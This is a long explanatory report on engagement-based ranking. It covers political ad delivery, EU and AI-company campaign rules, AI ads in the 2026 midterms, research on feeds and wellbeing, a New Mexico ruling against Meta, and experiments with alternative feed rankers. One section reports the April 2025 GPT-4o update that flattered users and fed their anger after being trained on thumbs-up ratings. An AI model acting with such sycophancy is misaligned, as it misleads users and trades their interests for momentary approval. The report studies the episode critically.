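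In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought political ads on Facebook, varying the candidate and the audience. They reported in 2021 that Facebook in effect charged more to reach users it judged unlikely to agree with an ad, and that the effect was strongest for small budgets. Under such a system, a candidate pays extra to try to win over opponents, and a charity may pay extra to inform people who doubt its message.

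Platforms have since restricted the targeting options that sponsors can choose. In 2020 Google limited targeting for US election ads mainly to age, gender and postcode, and under its current policy, *Political content*, restrictions vary by region. In 2022 Meta removed options for targeting people by interests related to politics, religion or health. Neither change stopped the platforms from predicting who would respond. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta had to reduce differences by sex and estimated race in who saw housing ads, but this requirement did not cover political ads.

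Later evidence suggests that delivery still mattered. A study published in 2024 examined more than 80,000 ads that ran on Meta's platforms during Germany's 2021 federal election. The people who saw the ads often differed from the people the parties had targeted, and populist parties got more views per euro than other parties. The study was observational, so the populists may have made ads that people responded to more, but an engagement-based auction would still reward them for that.

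### The EU's political advertising regulation

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect on 10 October 2025, lets platforms use personal data to target or deliver online political ads only if the person provided the data directly and gave separate consent to its use for political ads. Platforms may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Each ad needs a label, with a notice of who paid for it, how much they paid, and which election it concerns. If the platform used personal data, it must also explain the main factors that determined who saw the ad and whether an AI system helped choose the audience.

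A "paid for by" label shows Dana whose side an ad is on, and an AI label shows that someone used AI to make it. The EU notice comes closest to explaining why she is seeing the ad, but it doesn't disclose that the campaign tested twenty versions and chose the one that most persuaded people like her.

Few voters will see such notices on the biggest platforms, because Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Its withdrawal also covered ads on social issues, so charities lost a way to inform people. Parties can still post for free, but the platform's ranking weights then determine how far their messages spread.

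### What AI companies let campaigns do

A campaign that uses a commercial AI model also has to follow the developer's rules. OpenAI has the strictest detailed rules. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaign messaging at scale, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out. Campaigns may use OpenAI's tools for internal memos, polling summaries and speeches that a person will deliver. The company says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. It also accepts no political ads on its platform. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company designs ChatGPT not to nudge users by hiding relevant facts.

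Anthropic initially banned all campaign and lobbying content, then relaxed the ban. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the ban had also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, Anthropic prohibited deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. By late November 2026, its *Usage Policy* no longer had a clause on voter targeting. In its own tests of Claude, the company treats writing campaign content as a legitimate request.

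The two companies would therefore answer some requests differently:

| A campaign wants | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A speech for the candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed |
| Thousands of honest emails adapted to different groups of voters | Banned | No specific ban |
| Help deciding which voter gets which message | Banned | Banned in 2025, no specific ban by late November 2026 |
| A public chatbot that argues for the candidate | Banned | No specific ban, but it must disclose that it is AI, and the campaign may not hide its sponsorship |
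| A fake statement by an opponent, presented as real | Banned | Banned |

Both companies want their own chatbots to inform people without steering them. Anthropic's rules give customers more room to build a system that persuades, provided it doesn't deceive. The Reyes chatbot told Dana nothing false, so it might comply with these rules, although its silence about the bus cuts could violate a strict reading of Anthropic's ban on misleading political information.

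Bernard found that Perplexity, an AI search company, bans use for political campaigns, while Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy as of June 2026. In November 2023 Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative AI ad tools (Paul, 2023), but it did not ban ads made with other companies' tools. Campaigns can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use.

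### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which American campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count:

| Count as of | AI ads identified | Spent on showing them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
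| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million |
| November | Nearly 300 | More than $187 million |

The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. The final total for the 2026 midterms was more than 3,000 times as much, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, but *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*, UA.News' summary of a CNBC report, attributes more than 90% of the spending to Republicans. The second version fits the October count better, in which Republicans accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the money.

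Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and looking for AI-generated images in the ads they already tracked. They missed ads in which AI use was hard to see, so the totals are too low. More than 70% of the 220 ads in the October count had no AI disclaimer. The true share was probably higher, because searching for disclaimers makes ads with them easier to find.

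No federal law requires such a label. About 30 states have rules on deepfakes in campaign ads, but not all of them require a disclaimer. Google requires election advertisers to disclose synthetic content (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*), and Meta does so in certain cases. Labels can also be easy to miss. UA.News reports that one Paxton video of Talarico showed its AI label for only three seconds.

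Strategists from both parties doubted that AI-generated ads had changed many votes, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought many were too absurd to work, such as one with Democrats hiding in a Trojan horse to take over Michigan. Many of the Republicans the ads supported lost, but this doesn't show whether the ads helped, because groups often spend most where a race is close or going badly, and nobody compared similar voters who had and hadn't seen the ads.

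These were also mostly videos that opponents could watch and answer, and we can learn little from them about private conversations tailored to one voter. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist in Texas, told NPR that he expects the next AI ads to target specific people based on their online behaviour. OpenAI's current rules do not allow campaigns to use its tools for that.

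## Whether engagement measures what is good for users

A click on a political ad is weak evidence that the ad changed anyone's mind. Similarly, the clicks and hours people give a feed may not show that it does them any good. Defenders of engagement ranking think clicks and hours usually do show this, while critics think people often respond to posts they don't want and would be better off without.

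To test whether engagement measures what is good for users, researchers have asked people whether they want the posts an engagement-based system picked for them. They have also paid people to leave a platform to see whether they feel worse.

### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied this question with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, without displaying them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a single random order. They judged how angry or happy the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether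 they wanted to see tweets like it.

Someone may have an angry feed simply because they follow angry people. The chronological feed shows what a user's choice of accounts would produce on its own, so the researchers could separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of that choice.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings varied in the chronological feed. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

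| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers wanted tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
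| Readers wanted tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Defenders of engagement can point out that users said they preferred the ranked feed overall. But the preference was very small, considering how much less people used Twitter when their feed was chronological. On politics, people's behaviour conflicted with their stated wishes, since the ranking favoured political tweets that they said they wanted less.

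Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own feed and left readers happier.

The new feed also had a drawback, because it reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. It showed fewer tweets from political opponents and did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Someone who enjoys posts mocking the party they vote against would get much the same feed whether it was ranked by their survey answers or their clicks.

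Because there were only three possible scores, some tweets tied, and the researchers at first broke ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets that were not hostile to the other side, the feed contained far less hostility and did not show people more of their own side. This change was made for the public's benefit, and because it affected only ties, it did not override anything users had said they wanted.

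The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. The third feed could draw on only twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Participants rated their feeds at a single moment, and Milli and colleagues did not follow them to see whether a feed they wanted was good for them over time.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 715 X users, reports that the correlation between users' values and the values X amplified was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, it was slightly positive for Republicans. But the correlation between users' values and the values they thought X amplified was positive for both parties. A company that asked its users whether the feed reflected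 their values would therefore get a more flattering answer than one that examined the posts.

### Adults who leave Facebook or Instagram

In October 2025, *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total. In some trials, participants gave up at least one platform completely, and in others they cut down. On average, depression symptoms fell by 0.25 standard deviations. Results were mixed across trials, and at least one trial of complete abstinence found no benefit.

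These trials had about 150 participants each, which is a reason for caution because small trials that find nothing are less likely to be published. People who know they are taking a break from social media may also report feeling better because they expect to.

A far larger experiment found a much smaller effect. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27% of them to stay off it for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

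Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. An effect of 0.060 would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. It is about a fifth of the 0.27 average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

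For a typical adult, then, leaving did not do the harm that a simple reading of revealed preference predicts, but it did little good either. Two features of the experiment help to explain the size of the effect:

- Participants mostly moved to other apps. Facebook use fell by 37 minutes a day, but total app use fell by only 9. People who left Instagram did not significantly reduce their total app use at all. Much of the experiment therefore compared Facebook and Instagram with rivals such as TikTok and YouTube, which also rank by predicted engagement.
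- Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, and only those willing to leave for $25 a week could join. Anyone who valued Facebook at more than that stayed out, so the experiment may have missed the people who benefit most from it.

Meta employees helped run the study, but the outside academics, whom Meta did not pay, had the final say over the analysis and the text.

### Teenagers, and the dispute over small effects

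Everyone in that experiment was an adult. The participants closest in age to teenagers were women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 standard deviations after leaving Instagram, nearly three times the average for that platform. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so the result is more likely to be due to chance. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users.

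Most evidence on teenagers comes from studies that follow them without changing what they do. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* tracked 1,195 young people in Melbourne with yearly surveys. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day had 6.3 more cases of severe depressive symptoms per 100 teenagers a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. The estimates adjust for other known influences, but an unmeasured one, such as trouble at home, could have caused both the heavy use and the depression.

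Sceptics argue that if social media had caused the decline in teenagers' mental health since about 2012, people who quit would improve by much more than the trials show. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, answers that the trials usually measure the effect of quitting for a few weeks after years of use, while the theory concerns the effect of joining as a child and staying for years. A habit of comparing yourself with others may form quickly at 13 and survive three weeks away from Instagram at 16.

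The number of people who quit matters even more. A girl who gives up Instagram still has classmates who arrange parties there and show her posts about herself. Suppose that each daily hour on an app lowers a pupil's wellbeing by 1 point, and that having most of her class on it lowers her wellbeing by another 4 because her friends have stopped meeting after school. If she alone gives up two hours a day, she gains 2 points, which is the effect a trial that randomises individuals will measure, but if the whole class gives it up, she gains 6.

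Felton does not claim that the larger effect exists, and accepts that economic conditions may also have harmed teenagers. The benefits of quitting could fade as people get used to it, in which case a longer trial would find a smaller effect. Researchers also disagree about whether the existing results are small. Still, Felton seems right that small effects on individuals cannot rule out large effects on a generation.

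One natural experiment did involve whole communities, when Facebook reached American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005. A 2022 study that Allcott and colleagues cite found that students' mental health worsened when Facebook arrived. The site had no news feed at the time, so engagement ranking could not have caused the harm. A social network can apparently be bad for students even without an algorithm choosing their posts, in which case changing the ranking would solve only part of the problem.

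### What a court found in Meta's files

In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draws on company documents that academic researchers rarely see.

One, a presentation from May 2020, described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" that keep them coming back to Instagram. It also contained a graphic with arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. A company that judges its product by time spent will therefore count it as a loss when a teenager gets no notifications, even at 2 a.m.

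A presentation on late-night use from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use over a single week, and that 7.4% used the app at hours that probably cut into their sleep. These are behavioural signs, not diagnoses, and most teenagers did not show them. But Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico alone in March 2024, so even 7.4% would be more than 14,000 teenagers if the share were similar there.

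The court also found that Instagram's recommendations connected adults with children. In internal tests in June 2019, people who followed minors' accounts received suggestions for similar accounts and photos of teenagers. Teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children to abuse them. In October 2020 a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Arturo Béjar, who once led a user protection team at Meta, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including an interest in little girls.

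This is the clearest case of engagement failing to measure what is good for users. The system worked as designed, accurately predicting that the adult would follow the accounts, and a better prediction would have made the harm worse.

The judge concluded that autoplay, endless scrolling, visible like counts and notifications make a product very hard for many people, especially adolescents, to stop using. He also found that recommendations can trap users in harmful feedback loops.

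Meta's main answer was that many things shape teenagers' mental health. It could cite the US Surgeon General, who lists genes, brain chemistry, family and neighbourhood as influences, and a National Academies report that mentions gun violence, poverty and isolation. Three of Meta's expert witnesses testified that the studies do not definitively show that social media causes harm. Teenagers also use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% TikTok and 50% Instagram.

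The judge agreed that the harm had many causes and that Meta shared responsibility with other companies, but he did not accept this as a defence. Under New Mexico law, something can be a cause of a harm if it contributes significantly, even if other things contribute too. If poverty or violence had already made children in the state more vulnerable, Meta was still responsible for making things worse.

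He also accepted estimates by Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state. Ward calculated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media, and that they made up 21% of all children with such a concern. These figures cover every platform, not just Meta's. They rest largely on a 2023 survey of pupils, adjusted for the other influences it recorded, so they have the same weakness as the Melbourne study. Meta's expert criticised them, but the judge found the criticism incomplete. His ruling is good evidence of what Meta knew and how its products behaved, but weaker evidence of the size of the harm, which a court can settle for legal purposes without an experiment.

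### Heavy users

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's impulsive self prolongs sessions that their planning self would end. The model predicts that some of the heaviest users gain least from their time. In the large deactivation experiment, however, the heavier-using half of participants did not benefit significantly more from leaving than the lighter-using half.

But splitting users into two halves reveals little about extreme use, because a modest average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Meta's own data showed that the 1% of New Mexico teenagers who used Facebook most spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. Suppose leaving would improve the mood of the top 1% of users by one standard deviation and do nothing for everyone else. The top 1% make up 2% of the heavier half, so the average gain in that half would be 0.02 standard deviations, too small for even this experiment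 to detect reliably.

Surveys find worse mental health among very frequent users of social media. New Mexico high school students who used it more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than students who used it less, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide. Some of them may have used social media more because they were already unhappy, so the survey can help identify students who may be at risk, but it cannot show how much of the difference social media caused.

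### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users had seemed to like the new version, but it flattered them, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had to begin withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained a few days later that it had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It said the signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had made several changes at once, so it could not say how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

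The tests before launch had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its launch process and went ahead with the launch. It later said this had been the wrong decision.

The episode is also a problem for critics of engagement, because a thumbs-up is an explicit judgement, closer to a stated preference than a click or an extra minute of use. Users gave it straight after reading an answer, when praise is most pleasant and before they had acted on any of the advice. Asking people what they want therefore helps only if they are asked late enough to know how things turned out.

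Researchers have begun to run quitting trials with AI as well. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 people and paid one group $80 ($40 a week) to stop using AI. The control group received one day's worth of the same payment. As the title indicates, those who stopped became less lonely and had more contact with other people. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so the trial could easily miss an effect as small as Facebook's.

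### The study that would settle it

The trial that comes closest is under way in Bradford, in the north of England. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a registry of clinical studies, describes a plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 and randomise whole school year groups. An app will limit half of the year groups to one hour of social media a day and block it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., while for the other half it will only record use. The researchers will compare pupils' anxiety after six weeks and expect to finish in May 2027. University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* calls it the world's first major scientific trial of reducing social media use among adolescents.

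Randomising year groups goes some way towards answering Felton, because most of a pupil's classmates will face the same limits. But pupils will still have friends in other years and at other schools, and six weeks is short. The trial may also be too small to find an effect like the one in adults. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations takes about 16/*d*² people in each group. Pupils in the same year resemble one another, so each adds less information than a stranger would. If 2% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups of 125, the 4,500 pupils are worth about 1,300 independent people:

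4,500 / (1 + 124 × 0.02) ≈ 1,300

That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, but not 0.06. Adjusting for pupils' anxiety at the start would make somewhat smaller differences detectable.

Pupils may also get round the limits. The UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) tested restrictions with families of 13- to 17-year-olds. A daily limit caused anger, and many teenagers switched to other devices. A night-time curfew went better. Families reported better sleep, and many kept the curfew after the study ended, which is some evidence that they wanted it on reflection.

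Even a clear result from Bradford would concern how much teenagers use social media. It could not show whether engagement is a bad objective, because both groups will see feeds ranked in the same way. To test that, researchers would have to keep the app and the time limits the same and change only the ranking. They would need a platform's cooperation, since only the company can change its feed for everyone in a school, and the New Mexico court did not order Meta to change its algorithms.

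The researchers would randomise whole schools, so that pupils in half of them saw the posts they were most likely to engage with and pupils in the rest saw the posts they were most likely to say, a week later, had been worth their time. The study would start with 13-year-olds opening their first accounts and last at least a school year. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations among the heaviest tenth of users, it would need about 800 of those users and so 8,000 pupils in total, and more because pupils within a school tend to be similar. At the end, every pupil would try the other feed for a month and then choose which to keep. If engagement is a good measure of what benefits users, pupils with the engagement feed should be no more anxious and sleep no worse than the others, and most pupils should choose it.

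## What changes when a feed is ranked for something else

Outside researchers can change what volunteers see in a web browser, though only a platform can change the feed for a whole school. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds this way on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the US presidential election. The researchers paid volunteers to install a Chrome extension. When a participant opened one of the three sites, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before any appeared. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back unchanged after the same delay, so slower pages could not explain a difference between the groups. The final sample had 9,386 people.

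### The five rankers

The core team chose two of the rankers, and a panel of academics picked the other three in a competition:

- Uprank Bridging orders posts and comments by the average of six scores from a Google classifier, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic uses the same six scores and subtracts penalties for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
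- Diverse Approval replaces posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable. The model scores each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and a post needs at least 3 from both.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California.
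- Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the user already sees. They make up at most 15% of the feed.

The penalties in the second ranker can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a well-argued but insulting post about a politician averages 0.5 on the six good qualities, 0.6 on manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering, and 0.6 on toxicity. A friend's holiday caption scores 0.3, 0 and 0.1 on the same measures. The first ranker places the political post higher, by 0.5 to 0.3. The second subtracts half of the manipulation and toxicity scores, which gives the political post 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the caption 0.3 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the caption goes first.

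These two rankers score posts by tone. Diverse Approval scores them by who would approve, as Community Notes does, but it uses a language model's guesses instead of real ratings, and the team did not systematically check those guesses.

### What changed for users

The researchers measured affective polarisation by asking participants how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across the five rankers, the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side shrank by 0.027 standard deviations. On the warmth question alone, the gap averaged about 40 degrees and fell by about 1.5. Participants warmed a little towards the other side and cooled a little towards their own.

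The table shows the effect of each ranker. Figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Reported experiences (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
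| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Of the five rankers, Diverse Approval is the most similar to Community Notes. It reduced polarisation least, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that any ranker reduced it more than another.

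The column for reported experiences comes from questions about the previous two weeks, such as whether people had made a meaningful connection on a site, learned something useful there or seen something bad for the world. The answers became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people did not follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced ones that users valued.

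The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than for the fall in polarisation. If the rankers had no effect, a fall in polarisation as large as the one the team found would occur about 2% of the time, and the worse experiences only about 0.2% of the time. The team had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten independent outcomes there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look as good as the polarisation result by luck. All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, though weaker because they were all compared with the same control group.

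The team found no overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. The news quiz asked people which of five recent headlines were true, and even Add News did not raise scores. Participants who were not Democrats did about 0.15 standard deviations worse on the quiz with the new feeds, while Democrats did no worse. That difference comes from one of dozens of subgroup comparisons, so it could easily be chance, but it would be worth checking in a new sample for anyone who wants feeds to inform voters.

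### What it would cost the companies

Stray and colleagues report headline figures for active time of 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. They present these as averages over all five rankers, but report nearly identical figures, to three decimal places, for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone. The five separate estimates in the table average −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The headline figures therefore probably cover only the two Uprank Bridging rankers, and the gain on X across all five is likely to be less than half as large.

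A third of a minute is a meaningful change because participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the monitored browser, three on X and just under two on Reddit. Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Companies have rejected changes that led to losses far smaller than 7%, so the Facebook figure is hard to reconcile with the title of the team's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Across the three sites combined, time fell by about 2%, which could be chance.

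The increase in time spent on X is the opposite of what we would expect if X's own ranking already kept people there as long as possible. At the time, X gave replies a large weight, which favoured ragebait. A feed with less ragebait may have lost some replies but kept readers longer. But Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute, so changing the objective does not automatically increase time spent.

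Time spent is also a poor measure of revenue. The extension left ads where they were, so participants who scrolled less saw fewer of them, but the researchers had no data on what advertisers paid. If a new ranking cut the number of ads people saw by 2% and advertisers paid 3% more to appear beside calmer posts, revenue would rise by about 1%. If angry users click on more ads, a calmer feed could reduce revenue by more than 2%. Some participants may also have moved to the same site's phone app, where the extension could not track them, and the researchers would have recorded that as lost time. The team also could not estimate the effect on retention a year later.

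### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X. Their browser extension passed political posts to a language model, which looked for eight signs of hostility towards the other party or towards democratic rules, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. The researchers recorded three days of ordinary use and then changed the feeds for seven days. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other inserted extra ones. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans finished the study.

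People whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, and people whose feeds contained more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Each result only just reaches statistical significance, and the first could plausibly be as small as 0.2 degrees or as large as 4.1. But the two experiments moved people's feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Moving hostile posts down also reduced the anger and sadness people reported when asked in their feed, but the difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

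Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.1 and see signs of replication, but the figures measure different things. Piccardi's is the change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray's is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Some of Stray's change came from people cooling towards their own party. Warmth towards the other party probably rose by less than a degree in Stray's experiment.

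In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time, likes or reposts. Accounts of the version later published in *Science* describe a small drop in use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. According to ScienceBlog, they were slightly more likely to engage with the posts they did see. The change would therefore look like a success to a company that judged it by engagement rate, but not to one that judged it by time spent.

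This loss of time on X contrasts with the gain from Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which also pushed hostile posts down. People may use a calmer feed less in the first week and more later, as YouTube found when it demoted tabloid videos. Participants' instructions also differed between the two studies. Piccardi's team told participants to use X every day, and only on the web, so they were not using it quite as they normally would.

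### Switching the algorithm off and on

The best-known experiments on feeds and polarisation took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. They replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, showed less from sources that shared the user's politics, or removed political ads. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, though the chronological feed did change how much political content people saw.

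Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested that inference by turning the algorithm on for some users and off for others. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one.

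As in the Meta experiment, people who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not significantly change their political views. But those who moved the other way became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also used X more than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or well-being.

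The researchers found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts and demoted traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off. Someone who turns off the algorithm therefore still sees posts from accounts it led them to follow. This could also explain the Meta result, because Facebook's users had spent years with its algorithm before the experiment began.

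The comparison is limited because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who accepted X's default. They may have been easier to influence, perhaps because they were new to the algorithm. Still, the experiment shows that a feed can change people's opinions without making them more hostile, so a company that checked only polarisation would miss the change.

### Why the results differ

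| Experiment | People | Time with a changed feed | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Facebook and Instagram users | About three months for the chronological feed | Chronological order, no reshares, fewer like-minded sources, or no political ads | None detected |
| Feed switch on X, 2023 | 4,965 users | Seven weeks | Algorithmic or chronological order | None detected |
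| Hostile posts on X, 2024 | 1,256 Democrats and Republicans | Seven days | Hostile political posts moved down or added | Warmth towards the other party up 2.1 degrees, or down 2.5 |
| Five rankers, 2024–25 | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit | Three to four months before the last survey | Posts reordered, replaced or added | Gap between the parties down 1.5 degrees |

The choice of platform cannot fully explain the different results, because one experiment on X found an effect on polarisation and another did not. A more likely explanation is which posts the researchers moved. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the feed in Piccardi's experiment, and the extension removed 91% of them from view. Chronological order drops some angry posts that the algorithm would have picked, but it does not target hostility, so it still shows whatever the angriest accounts a user follows have just written.

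The samples also differ. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only Democrats and Republicans, and turned away people whose feeds were less than 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The feed-switching experiment accepted anyone who used X several times a month. Many of them would have seen little politics, so a new feed had less to change. In Stray's experiment, when the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the rankers started, the fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Much of the overall effect may have come from X, although a smaller sample also makes any effect harder to detect.

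The length of a study probably matters too, but it is difficult to say whether a longer one would find larger or smaller effects. A survey taken the day after a week of calmer posts may measure a mood that would fade, but longer exposure gives people time to follow new accounts, which is how X's algorithm kept its influence. Timing may also matter, because Piccardi's participants joined in July and August 2024, when the campaign was unusually tense and people may have reacted more strongly to political posts.

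### Whether effects this small matter

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 51st. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in warmth between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. That fall is less than 4% of the present gap.

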